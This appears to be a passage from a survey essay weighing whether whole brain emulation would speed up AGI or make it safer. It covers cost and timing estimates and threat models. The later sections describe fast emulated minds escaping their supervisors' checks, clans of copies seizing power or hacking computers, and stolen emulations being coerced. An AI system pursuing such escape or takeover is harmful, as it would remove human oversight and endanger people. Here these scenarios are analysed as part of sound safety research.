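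The essay accepts that pure copying is possible in principle. With a scanner that recorded every atom, a project could simulate a brain and learn nothing about it. A real project would need shortcuts, which would involve partial models. In any case, a tool that can copy a whole brain can copy a patch of cortex, which AI developers could train without understanding it. Some supporters of emulation point out that engineers can read every internal value of today's AI systems and still not know how they work, so a scanned brain might be just as opaque. But developers have made AI systems more capable despite that opacity.

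Another option is to emulate only the fast electrical signals and leave out the update rules, on the theory that learning is the dangerous part. The author expects such a copy to be accurate for perhaps 30 seconds but not for ten minutes, and to be about as useful as the language models people already have. The author concedes that it might turn out to be both easy to make and useful, which would weaken the argument considerably.

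Researchers could also fill the gaps in their data with machine learning, reproducing what they could measure and training the rest of the model until the whole behaved correctly. In 2024, two groups published fly models built partly this way, with some parameters fitted to behaviour or task performance. The essay describes two problems with this method. Training finds parts that work, which may not be the parts a human has, so the result might pass for a person for half a minute and then become alien. The method is also a ready-made procedure for turning an incomplete brain model into a more capable AI.

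Brunton's virtual fly, which walked using a worm's connectome, supports the first objection. It doesn't bear on the second, because a walking virtual fly isn't an advance in AI. The 2025 survey favors using neurons' structure to infer how they behave, and cites a finding that the size of a synapse predicts its strength in mouse cortex. Inferring behavior this way would reduce the need for training, but it would not supply the update rules.

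Most plans for emulation begin with small animals, and some supporters think this makes the work safe because an emulated mouse would never turn into a superintelligence. The author answers that somebody else could take the mouse model, make its cortex many times larger and train it while the original team was still working towards a human emulation.

The other reply is that AI companies are advancing so quickly that borrowing from emulation would make no difference. The author points out that a human emulation can help only if brains have some important ability that AI lacks. If a project captured that ability, AI companies could copy it too. If brains have no such advantage, emulation is much less appealing as a safety measure. The author also thinks spillover would matter under a ban on AGI research, because discoveries about the brain could help people get round the ban with small, hard-to-detect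 projects.

### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain

Byrnes responded to the essay in 2026, though he had made most of his argument in 2023. He agrees that a project to build a true human emulation is probably harmful, but calls this a weakly held guess. He objects to treating emulation research as one thing, because some knowledge about the brain would mainly help people build AGI and some would mainly help them align it.

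Byrnes's 2023 post divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie deeper, produce the innate drives that guide learning, among other functions. In AI terms, the deeper part calculates the reward and the rest learns from it. Byrnes presents this as his own theory. He regards the cortex's learning algorithm as dangerous knowledge because he takes seriously the idea that brain-inspired methods are the most plausible route to AGI. He discussed this route in the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025).

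Byrnes wants scientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, especially the circuits behind human social instincts, and the cortex as late as possible. If scientists understood the cortex first, developers would have algorithms capable of AGI and no idea how to give them anything like compassion. He says neuroscience is now going in the wrong order. Nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms work on the brain's learning systems, including the cortex, which he thinks is the easier problem because it is fairly uniform.

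He expects connectomes to help correct this. A map of the cortex mostly shows what one animal has learned, much as an AI model's trained parameters give only indirect evidence of the algorithm that set them. He thinks a larger map would add little, because scientists already have a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and, by his estimate, probably hundreds of thousands of papers on how the cortex is structured.

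Researchers have far more to learn from the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his 2026 reply, Byrnes describes a few thousand distinct groups of neurons there, each with a particular job, such as tracking loneliness. Specialist laboratories carefully characterise about ten groups a year, and at that pace the work would take centuries. Scientists know a lot about hunger circuits because they are relevant to obesity, but have neglected many others. A connectome could show which groups to study first. Byrnes would most like a human connectome, since he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

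Byrnes also wants to keep emulation available as an option. He thinks that if complete human connectomes existed before anyone understood the brain well enough to build a brain-like AGI, emulation might arrive soon after the AGI. It could still take years longer, because AI developers could use artificial substitutes for the parts they did not understand, and those would not be good enough for an emulation. Some memories might also depend on information that the wiring does not contain, and an adult brain might adapt badly to a new body. Byrnes therefore accepts the central point of the spillover argument, though he recommends more mapping.

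His case is weakest on timing. In 2023 he thought it was not crazy to hope for whole human connectomes in the 2030s. By 2026 he was talking about a bare-bones one in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if there were funding or technical problems. He thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive within 20 years, so the map could come too late or leave little time to interpret it. Interpreting it would be slow because a wiring diagram does not show which cells are responsible for compassion.

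### A plan to map five mammal brains

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose such a project. They ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map five brains and publish the results openly. The brains would come from a male and a female laboratory mouse; a prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs; a tree shrew, which is highly territorial; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies. Comparing them could show which reward circuits mammals share and which are linked to particular social habits.

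The budget is about $50 million for equipment and $100 million for running costs. The team would finish a male mouse connectome by the end of the second year, label reward circuits in the third, and invite alignment researchers to search the data in the fourth. Marblestone and Payne argue that current training methods shape what an AI system does but seem to leave its internal drives untouched. They think mammalian reward circuits could serve as a reference design for better ones, but cite no case where copying such a circuit has made an AI system safer.

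Both authors have a stake in the proposal. Payne runs E11 Bio, a brain-mapping organisation whose techniques the new project would use. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which set up E11. He also commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, which recommended E11, so the two arguments are not fully independent.

The plan departs from Byrnes's preferred order because it would map the cortex along with everything else, and anyone could download the data. Marblestone and Payne list brain-inspired chips and training in brain-inspired AI engineering among the benefits, but do not discuss whether the maps could speed up dangerous AI. According to the essay, publishing a connectome would probably make a partial emulation significantly easier to build. Byrnes expects only a marginal effect, because a connectome is a snapshot and cannot show learning as it happens. No existing experiment can decide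 between these two views.

### Delaying AGI or solving alignment

Byrnes and the essay's author both want the cortex's learning algorithm to stay obscure and AGI to come later. The author even finds it slightly plausible that mapping alone does more good than harm. They disagree about what to give up to delay AGI. The author would oppose almost any research that noticeably improves our understanding of how brains produce intelligence, but would welcome neuroscience that helps raise human intelligence. Byrnes would accept a small risk of earlier AGI in return for a good chance of learning something important about alignment. He doubts that enhancing people would change the balance much, since smarter people would speed up AI as well as safety research.

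AI-safety researchers have often justified work that might bring AGI slightly closer by promising large gains in safety. The author distrusts this trade, believing that the gains did not follow and that funders could not tell which projects were worth the risk. Byrnes agrees that the record is poor but thinks each proposal should still be judged on its merits. He also argues that research on reward is a special case. Developers need powerful learning algorithms to build AGI, but they hardly need to know how a brain produces kindness, so they are unlikely to discover it along the way.

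The two also disagree about timing. The author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it substantially. Byrnes considers such broad restraint extremely unlikely. He points out that it is still legal everywhere to do basic research that might lead to cheap new ways of enriching uranium. He wants slow projects such as connectomics to start early, because somebody will eventually have to align AGI if it can't be put off indefinitely.

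They also disagree about whether studying reward circuits could ever be enough. The author suspects that research safe enough to publish avoids the central question of what values are and how they survive in a mind that can change itself. Byrnes thinks this standard is too strict, because people hand the world to each new generation without knowing what it will do. The author replies that the next generation will have human values because it is human, whereas an AI built from scratch will not.

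### What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

The spillover argument would look stronger if AI developers had often benefited from brain research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, sorts 20 well-known advances in AI by how much they drew on neuroscience. Only two drew on it heavily: the original idea of a neural network, dated to 1958, and convolutional networks, a type of network widely used for images, dated to 1989. Five had a weak connection and 13 had none. Those 13 include backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Nothing on the list from after 2014 has any connection to neuroscience.

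Even some of the weak connections between neuroscience and AI are doubtful. Temporal-difference learning, which programs use to learn to predict rewards, came from psychology and mathematics. Neuroscientists found a matching dopamine signal in the brain nearly a decade later. A list like this depends on which advances its compiler includes and how they judge influence, but neuroscience's influence on AI has clearly declined since the early years.

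The essay's author also has the impression that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience, and explains this by saying that neuroscience has not yet learned much worth borrowing. This is reasonable, since the argument concerns research much closer to a human emulation than anything that exists today, but it also means that the historical record can hardly count against the claim. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is a partial test. The author grants that if the data are already good, the lack of a resulting leap in AI is some evidence against the worry, although human cortex might be different.

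### The one-day estimate

The memo also gives the only numerical estimate of spillover among these works, which is that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation is in the appendices, most of which were written by Claude, an AI model. The memo's author thinks emulation would arrive too late to make AGI safer, so the low figure does not come from an enthusiast for the technology.

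The calculation divides the $100 million by one year's spending on relevant neuroscience, then multiplies by neuroscience's share of AI progress. The result is a fraction of a year.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of annual spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| AGI comes sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

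The number of years until AGI cancels out, because a longer wait makes the $100 million a smaller share of total neuroscience spending but also leaves more AI progress for neuroscience to contribute to. The memo labels the result as days "per year of AI timeline", but its reasoning implies that the figure is the total number of days.

The first input is mostly judgement. The memo's author puts neuroscience's contribution at a generous 20% over the whole history of AI, about 5% over the past 15 years and close to nothing over the past five. AI companies and laboratories spend $100 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development, while the relevant parts of neuroscience receive $2 billion to $4 billion. The author argues that if neuroscience contributed much more than its share of this spending, about 2%, the AI industry would be making a huge mistake by not funding it. The author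 settles on an average of 3% but considers zero the most likely value.

To allow for a sudden breakthrough, the author imagines a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience finds something that speeds up AI by five years. That averages one year gained per decade, or 10%, the same as the high figure in the table. But an average can make a rare, serious event look harmless. On the same assumptions, $100 million would have about a 1 in 500 chance of bringing AGI five years closer, and people who think early AGI could kill everyone may not regard that as negligible.

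The spending figures are inconsistent. The calculation is based on $1 billion to $2 billion a year for relevant neuroscience, the budget comparison uses twice that, and the main text gives about $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. Using the lowest figure raises the central estimate only to about two days.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI no more than a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience. Under the spillover argument, it would help more, because an emulation project deliberately looks for what makes brains intelligent. Nobody has measured the ratio, but if emulation research were ten times as useful to AI developers, the central estimate would rise to about eight days.

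A $100 million budget is roughly what Schons expects a fly or zebrafish emulation to need, but he expects a human one to need tens of billions. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring AGI forward by about 11 weeks on the central figures and by a year on the high ones. So the estimate is fairly reassuring about small mapping projects, but much less so about the full human emulation that the essay's author opposes.

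## Whether emulated humans would make advanced AI safer

People who want brain emulation for AI safety usually hope that a copied human would start with human values. Developers train an AI system towards goals they can only partly check, and it may end up pursuing something else. A copy of a careful and decent person would presumably stay careful and decent. Its operators could run it faster than a living brain, or run many copies at once, to work on alignment before anyone built AGI.

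Emulated people might also do work that companies would otherwise hand to riskier AI systems, and supporters on web forums expect this to reduce demand for those systems. They also argue that emulated people would be cheap to consult, so developers could bring human judgement into many more of an AI system's decisions. They think a society with emulated people would learn to police its large computers, if only because emulated people would fear being enslaved on a private server. But they admit that fast digital workers would make the economy grow, which would leave more money for AI research, and that rapid social change could leave governments less able to cope.

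### Emulation as a platform for safe AI

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presented a case she had worked out with Carl Shulman. They began with why AGI could change the world abruptly. If computing hardware accumulates for years before somebody writes the first AGI, its owners could make billions of copies almost at once and move it to faster machines. Copies of one program would cooperate easily, and an AGI as good at research as its designers could improve its own design. Salamon thought most changes on that scale would kill people, because only a small part of the range of possible values would leave human arrangements intact.

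Most of those reasons also apply to emulated humans, so Salamon and Shulman did not think a world of emulations would be stable. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it sooner. A world of emulations would therefore develop AGI unless research stopped for good. Salamon named four outcomes that would be stable: human extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion (a rapid climb in capability as AI improves AI) and an uncontrolled one. She considered emulation worth having only if it improved the odds of reaching a good stable outcome, which she thought it probably did.

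Salamon argued that fast emulations could give a leading project more time for safety work before its rivals caught up. Developers in an arms race have a reason to drop safety work for speed, but a project that is far ahead can be somewhat more cautious. She put the American lead in building the atomic bomb at four years. With a lead that long, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to design safety measures.

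Salamon counted it as an advantage that emulations would run faster on each new generation of hardware, and so keep pace with the AI programs they were studying. However, their experiments would not speed up with them. An AI training run that takes one day would last almost three years for a researcher living at 1,000 times normal speed. The researchers would get only four years of experiments during the 4,000 years of thought. How useful the extra time is depends on how far people can solve alignment by thinking, and AI-safety researchers have never agreed on that.

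Salamon also expected some social benefits. People know roughly what humans are like, so they could prepare laws and safeguards for emulations in advance. Emulations might think further ahead because they need not age, and might take further dangers seriously after living through one radical change. She also described a much more controlled arrangement, in which the operators test a person repeatedly, restart them from a saved copy each time, and put them in a narrow role where their behaviour is predictable. She compared it to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate at any moment, and acknowledged that moral objections might rule it out.

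She was least certain that emulation could come first. It needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three would also speed up brain-like AI. She mentioned one other possible order, in which a partly controlled AGI helps people build emulations, which then help them build a better AGI. That order now looks more likely than the one she hoped for, because AI is advancing quickly and Schons expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s.

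### The uploading moonshot

The idea came back in 2023, when the computer scientist David Dalrymple, known as davidad, presented a plan at the Foresight Institute's workshop. He thought it could produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. That November he defended it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion with Sandberg, Thiergart and the forum user jacobjacob, who organised it. Jacobjacob said uploading appealed to him because it would make alignment researchers themselves run faster, whereas most plans for surviving AGI involve slowing AI down or making the researchers more productive. He compared this with OpenAI's proposal at the time to build an automated alignment scientist, and thought a mind of human origin might come with a better guarantee of its values than a language model.

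The plan relies on an argument about which parts of the brain a scan has to capture. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else involved in a fast reaction must therefore be electrical, and voltage differences in tissue exist only across cell membranes. So a scan needs to capture the membranes and synapses but can ignore most of the cell's other machinery.

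Davidad did not think that a map of shapes and connections would be enough, because proteins in the membrane determine how each neuron responds. He guessed that dozens of kinds of protein matter and that a scan would have to measure the density of each at every point. He was about 70% confident that this would be a serious obstacle, and about 30% confident that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be one.

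A reader objected that most of what people care about takes longer than five minutes, not three seconds. Slow thought may depend on changes in the synapses, which the argument from reaction times does not cover. Jacobjacob recalled that davidad himself had compared a possible upload to the patient H.M., who could not form new memories. Such a memory deficit would be a serious problem for a plan to emulate alignment researchers, who have to remember their earlier work.

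The discussion includes two estimates of the cost of imaging, and the gap between them shows how much depends on those proteins. With expansion microscopy, davidad calculated as follows:

- The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swelling it elevenfold in each direction makes that about 1.9 cubic metres.
- One microscope covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
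- To finish in ten years, the project needs about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

Davidad's alternative was a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. He estimated that if current speeds improved tenfold, the work would take 300 beamlines ten years. At $10 million per beamline, that would cost $3 billion. But X-rays can distinguish very few kinds of protein, so this method works only if researchers can infer the proteins from the shapes of cells and synapses. He thought that to test that inference, they would have to measure the proteins by the slow method, at least in samples from every brain area.

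Both figures are rough. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* also points out that mass production makes equipment cheaper. If the price falls by a fifth each time output doubles, the last microscopes would cost 1.4% as much as the first. The participants did not get round to discussing the dangers, including spillover.

### How a trusted person could become an untrustworthy copy

An emulation of someone whom everyone trusts could still go wrong because of errors in its update rules. A 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for AI compares such errors to the effects of drugs. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepine sedatives impair memory, and lack of sleep disrupts the chemistry that makes memories last. Even a one-unit difference in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. By contrast, patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often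 still speak and reason, which suggests that fast electrical signals tolerate more error.

The memo concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would probably be coherent and recognisable, but would drift away from the original in personality, mood and learning. At worst it might be "effectively drunk or insane", or enter a state that no living brain can reach. The evidence about drugs is experimental, but applying it to emulations is an analogy. It still suggests that a short conversation would be a poor test, since the copy might seem normal at first and change over the following weeks.

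Machine learning could cause a less visible fault. In the 2023 discussion, Thiergart suggested that an AI system might fill the gaps between sparse tissue samples, which would save much of the scanning. Jacobjacob asked about going further and training a large model to predict neural activity the way language models predict text. Thiergart thought existing methods might manage this, given enough recordings, but that the result could be powerful without being aligned.

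Another participant agreed, and explained in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* why a true emulation should differ from a model trained on brain activity. The trained model has to generalise from examples, so its learning method affects what it does in new situations. An emulation built from the physical causes of that activity can calculate the response, so the training method doesn't matter. The participants were concerned about "humanish" systems, which look and act human but work differently. One of them was fairly optimistic, arguing that the simplest way to imitate a mind in many situations may be to be one, and that researchers could compare the causes of the copy's responses with those in living tissue. But the argument for trusting an emulation weakens as engineers train more of its parts instead of measuring them, and at present they would have to train a great many.

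Even a perfect copy might change over time. Salamon noted that emulations could try to improve themselves by editing their own brains or varying their education, then copying whichever version did best. She compared the brain to spaghetti code, tangled software in which any change may have effects elsewhere, and warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Selection makes this worse, because an operator who keeps the cleverest of a thousand altered copies has not tested them for kindness. According to the memo, small chemical changes already alter personality, and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger intervention. Its effects may be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI whose structure engineers chose.

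The copy would also live in very different conditions from the original person. At 1,000 times human speed, it would wait almost three years while a colleague outside took one day to write an answer. It would have to live alone or among other emulations, perhaps copies of itself. It might also have more power than any person has held. People are usually trustworthy when others can refuse to help them, expose them or stop them, but a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than its supervisors would escape most of those checks. No one has evidence about how a decent person would behave in that position, because nobody has been in it. Shulman and others have asked whether people could safely get useful work from emulations they do not trust, but that gives up the original reason for wanting a human copy.

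Emulations should be compared with AI systems, which are not trustworthy by default either. The memo's author argues that AI has the advantage because engineers can inspect, alter and test a language model far more easily than a brain, and will have put much more effort into doing so. Supporters of emulation answer that a flawed copy of a human still has mostly human values, whereas an AI built from scratch may have none. They may be right about small faults, but nobody could be sure that the faults described in the drug comparison and the argument about trained parts were small.

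### Groups of copies as superorganisms

In his 2010 working paper, Shulman described a danger that would remain even if every copy were faithful. He argued that competition between emulations would favour superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Biologists use the word for ant colonies, in which workers give up their own reproduction to help close relatives.

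The economics of copying could favor emulated people who accept being deleted. If an emulated engineer needs 2,000 hours to learn a job and the owner then makes 1,000 copies, the training works out to two hours per copy. When the job ends, every copy still occupies expensive hardware. Most people would refuse to be deleted, and a group that respected the refusal would have to keep paying for all of them. But some people might regard the other copies as themselves and care more about a shared aim than about whether a particular copy continues. A group founded by such a person could delete copies it no longer needed and restart from the trained version whenever it liked. It would do the same work for less money and could spend the savings on more copies. Over time, a larger share of the population would descend from the few people willing to live this way.

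Regularly restarting from a saved copy also helps keep the group united. Copies diverge as they have different experiences, and after some years they might disagree about the group's purpose. Restarting resets them before they have time to change their minds. Salamon remarked that a Big Brother could use the same method to keep people's goals from changing, and that a clan descended from one upload might take over by outcompeting everybody else or by hacking their computers.

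Such a group could be very dangerous to outsiders. Seizing power normally takes the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse or inform on the rest, and a superorganism would have no such dissenters. Shulman also saw a possible benefit, because groups that can bind their own members might more easily keep agreements with one another, including agreements not to race towards dangerous AI. He and Salamon had counted easy cooperation between copies in favour of emulation, but it is also what would make a superorganism dangerous.

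The argument rests on economics and evolutionary theory, with no data about emulations. It holds only if some people are willing to accept deletion, deletion saves enough money to decide who wins, and no law prevents it. If it is right, choosing trustworthy people to scan would not be enough, because competition would keep selecting among them afterwards.

### How soon after AGI

All of these plans depend on emulations arriving in time. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so the practical question is how quickly a superintelligent AI could produce an emulation. It could greatly speed up experimental design and image analysis, but laboratory work would still take months. The author lists three steps, each largely dependent on the one before.

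| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the update rules | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature, and the project needs two to four batches |
| Scan a mouse, emulate it and check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months | Every failed attempt adds weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Technicians or robots must fix, stain and image the tissue |

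These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The author gives about 6 months as a very optimistic total and more than 12 as a realistic one, although the estimate in the memo's summary is several years. Even the fast version assumes that the human scan has about $10 billion of equipment and that almost everything works at the first attempt. A cautious project would probably want to emulate a monkey before destroying a human brain, and this extra step would add time.

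A delay of a year or more is a problem because AI developers would keep working during it. By the time the first emulated researcher started work, the AI that made the emulation possible would be at least a year old, and its successors might already have settled the questions the researcher was supposed to study. The author therefore sees a role for emulations only if the world stops AI development at about the level of AGI and holds it there.

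### What an emulation would cost to run

The same memo estimates the hardware needed in H100s, a type of Nvidia graphics processor. It starts from a human model in the 2025 survey that updates each of its 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nearly all of those updates change nothing. The author assumes that programmers would update a synapse only when a spike reached it, which would make the whole program perhaps 10 to 50 times faster. Memory then becomes the main constraint, because the machine still has to store the state of every synapse, including the inactive ones.

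In the main text, the author puts this stored state at 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so an emulation would need 37,500 to 62,500 of them. The memo's headline figure is lower, at 10,000 to 40,000 chips, because the author assumes in an appendix that engineers could delete a large share of the weakest synapses.

| Case | Memory | Chips by division | Chips in the memo | Cost per hour in the memo |
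|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synapses deleted | 3.5 petabytes | 43,750 | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Moderate deletion | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Heavy deletion | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The central estimate of $40,000 an hour therefore depends on removing over two-fifths of the stored data, and without the rounding it would be $50,000. According to the appendix, nobody has validated this kind of pruning in a detailed brain simulation. Even the top row assumes that programmers can store many values at half the usual precision. If the values needed for learning require full precision, the total rises to about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips and $112,000 an hour. Pruning also conflicts with the purpose of the exercise, because if small errors in the synapses can act like a drug, deleting a large share of the synapses gives an operator less reason to trust the resulting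 person.

Speed is also limited. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons and takes 11 microseconds to update them. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time, so running at ten times human speed would leave only 10 microseconds per step, less than the update alone takes. The author considers about five times human speed feasible, allowing time for the chips to exchange signals. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give emulated researchers 20 years instead of 4,000.

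The author compares this with a skilled employee who costs $200 an hour. An emulation running at one to five times human speed would cost $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of work, or 40 to 200 times as much. The same 20,000 chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If 1% of the AI computing power forecast for the end of 2027 went to emulations, it would support about 50 of them, at a total cost of about $17.5 billion a year. So the claim that digital people would be cheap to consult looks wrong for the first generation.

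Running an emulation could become much cheaper. The memo mentions an estimate that the brain's useful work amounts to about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, several hundred times fewer than the emulation would perform. Engineers might train a small network to imitate the emulation, then run that network instead. The author thinks it could reproduce the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but is much less confident that it could do the same for how their beliefs would develop over months. Using it would also bring back the problem Thiergart raised, because the network would be a trained imitation of a person.

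### What $100 million would buy

At the end of the memo, the author estimates that investing $100 million in emulation before AGI arrives would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. For example, if AGI is ten years away, the whole field's work in that time might save two months afterwards, and $100 million would be about 15% of the field's spending. The saving is small because a superintelligent AI would redo most of the earlier research.

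Suppose governments have agreed to a moratorium on further AI development, and that it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. It survives for t months with probability e^(−ht). If emulations take T months to build, getting them d months sooner matters only if the moratorium lasts until they are ready and then collapses within the next d months. The chance of that is:

e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hd)) ≈ h·d·e^(−hT)

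With T = 12 and d = 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Chance of collapse each month | Chance of lasting 12 months | Chance that the 0.3 months matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 0.27% |
| 8.3% | 37% | 0.92% |
| 25% | 5% | 0.37% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Hurrying gains little if the moratorium is stable, because there is enough time anyway, or if it is very fragile, because it collapses before the emulations are ready, with or without the investment. The benefit is largest when h = 1/T, which here means an average moratorium of 12 months. The formula then reduces to d/(eT), or 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), which is about 0.9%. The author uses 0.3% as a more typical value, since the real collapse rate is unlikely to be the one that maximizes the benefit.

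The author then multiplies this 0.3% by two guesses, a 10% chance that copies of trusted people are useful for safety at all and a 10% chance that politics would permit a moratorium if they are. If both hold, the author assumes that having emulations in time would cut existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) by 10 percentage points. Multiplying 0.3% by 10% three times gives a reduction of 3 in a million for $100 million. The result changes in direct proportion to either guess.

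| Emulations are useful | A moratorium is possible | Reduction in existential risk from $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.75 in a million |
| 10% | 10% | 3 in a million |
| 50% | 10% | 15 in a million |
| 30% | 30% | 27 in a million |
| 50% | 50% | 75 in a million |

The author thinks spending $10 million might be worthwhile, because the first dollars save the most time, but spending $1 billion would not be. By the memo's figures, $10 million buys a reduction of 1.5 in a million. If either guess were 50% instead of 10%, $100 million would be just as good value per dollar. The memo bases its choice of 10% over 50% only on the author's judgement, so the calculation is more useful for showing which beliefs matter than for deciding whether to invest.

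It also leaves out the possible harm from speeding up AGI. The memo's spillover figures imply about a 1 in 500 chance that $100 million brings AGI five years closer. If losing those five years raised existential risk by as little as 0.15 percentage points, the expected harm would cancel the benefit in the central case.

### The case for investing anyway

The memo had drawn only two comments on the forum that lists it, so most replies to it have to come from supporters' earlier writing. One reply is that emulation might come first if AGI is far off or a treaty could delay it for decades. If a moratorium began before AGI existed, with emulations still 20 years away, and a large programme shortened the wait by one year, the highest possible value of d/(eT) would be 12 ÷ (2.718 × 240), or 1.8%, twice the memo's figure. If the programme saved five years, it would be about 9%. The result depends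 on the share of the wait that the money removes, which the memo's author puts very low, partly because they expect AI to do the work later.

Davidad's plan depends on money for the same reason. The memo's author estimates that the field receives only tens of millions of dollars a year, so its slow progress may be a poor guide to what a programme with hundreds of billions could do. The author accepts that spending on the scale of the AI industry would shift the dates, but doubts that anyone will provide it before AGI. A field this small could not absorb even $1 billion quickly, because building laboratories and training scientists takes years. If AGI is less than five years away, the author expects more funding to have almost no useful effect.

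Supporters also dispute how easily other sources could replace a human as an example of human values. The memo argues that researchers have little need for an emulation to serve this purpose, since language models have learned a rich picture of human values from human writing, and scientists can study living people without killing them. But a system can describe human values accurately without acting on them, and alignment researchers are trying to close that gap. A working emulation would at least be one digital mind that held such values as its own, provided it was a faithful copy. This is probably the strongest argument in favour of the idea.

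Others want the research for reasons unrelated to AI. Schons argues that emulations would help scientists study disease and consciousness, because researchers could manipulate them as freely as any computer model while keeping the realism of a real nervous system. The memo's calculation excludes those benefits, along with any part emulated people might play later, such as helping to decide slowly and carefully what humanity should do with advanced AI once the immediate danger has passed. Someone who values these uses could support emulation and still agree with the memo's author that it will probably come too late to make the first AGI safe.

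## Copying, theft, speed and conflict

An emulated worker or soldier would be a file. Whoever controlled the computer could copy it, pause it, speed it up, restore an earlier version or delete it, and a thief could steal a copy while leaving the original in place. Even a perfect emulation of a kind and sensible person would bring these dangers, because they come from what other people could do with the file.

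In an interview with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (notes published as *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, 2015), Peter Eckersley described how copying could change who holds power. He was then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. At present, a billionaire who leads badly will probably end up with an unsuccessful organisation, while a good manager with little money can sometimes build a powerful one. An emulation could spend its money on copies of itself, which would share its aims and need much less managing. Eckersley thought a thousand times the resources could then mean a thousand times the capacity.

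Owners could buy speed as well. Robin Hanson expects emulations to run at many different speeds, so that some would live a whole life while others were starting a single thought. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains his reasoning about cost. Doubling an emulation's speed takes about twice the computing power but about the same memory. Running an emulation at s times human speed therefore costs roughly M + sC, where M is the cost of memory and C is the cost of computing at human speed. Memory would be the main constraint for the first emulations, according to the 2026 memo on emulation and AI, so an owner could speed one up for little extra money until the chips reached their limit.

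### Whether attackers or defenders win

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether policy could make it safer. They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which the underlying research succeeds, and seems strongly connected to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

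Eckersley and Sandberg describe the security question as one of property rights in processing time, meaning whether a computer's owner can stop other people from using it. An emulation needs processing time to work and to go on existing. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights, but they expect it to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal.

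Suppose, for illustration, that ten hostile copies start breaking into other people's computers, and that every copy, old or new, seizes enough hardware each week to run one more. After ten weeks there would be 10,240 of them. A government that expected an enemy to do this would have a reason to do it first. One of the article's scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum. The threat is smaller while each copy needs a lot of hardware. At the memo's central estimate of 20,000 advanced chips per emulation, a thief would have to take over a large data centre to run one copy, without anyone noticing the missing capacity.

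An attacker could also steal emulated people. The thief could run an emulated engineer on a private server, threaten to delete them unless they worked, and restart them from the saved file after every refusal. The copy might suffer, and the thief could also use it to attack the original person. To get a password, for example, the thief could try different tricks on the copy, resetting it after each failure, until one worked, and then use that trick on the original.

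Security specialists call this kind of manipulation social engineering. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley warned that AI systems used for security might have similar weaknesses, which defenders could struggle to find before an attack. An emulated guard would presumably have ordinary human weaknesses, and so would every copy of that guard. Eckersley considered it an open question whether uniform defences are worse than varied ones. A uniform system can be very hard to break into if its owners invest heavily in it, but one successful break-in compromises everything.

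### Why sooner may be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects more gradual. If computers were barely powerful enough to run emulations, the first ones would be slow, expensive and few. If computers became much more powerful while scientists were still working on the brain, somebody could start a huge number of fast copies as soon as the last problem was solved.

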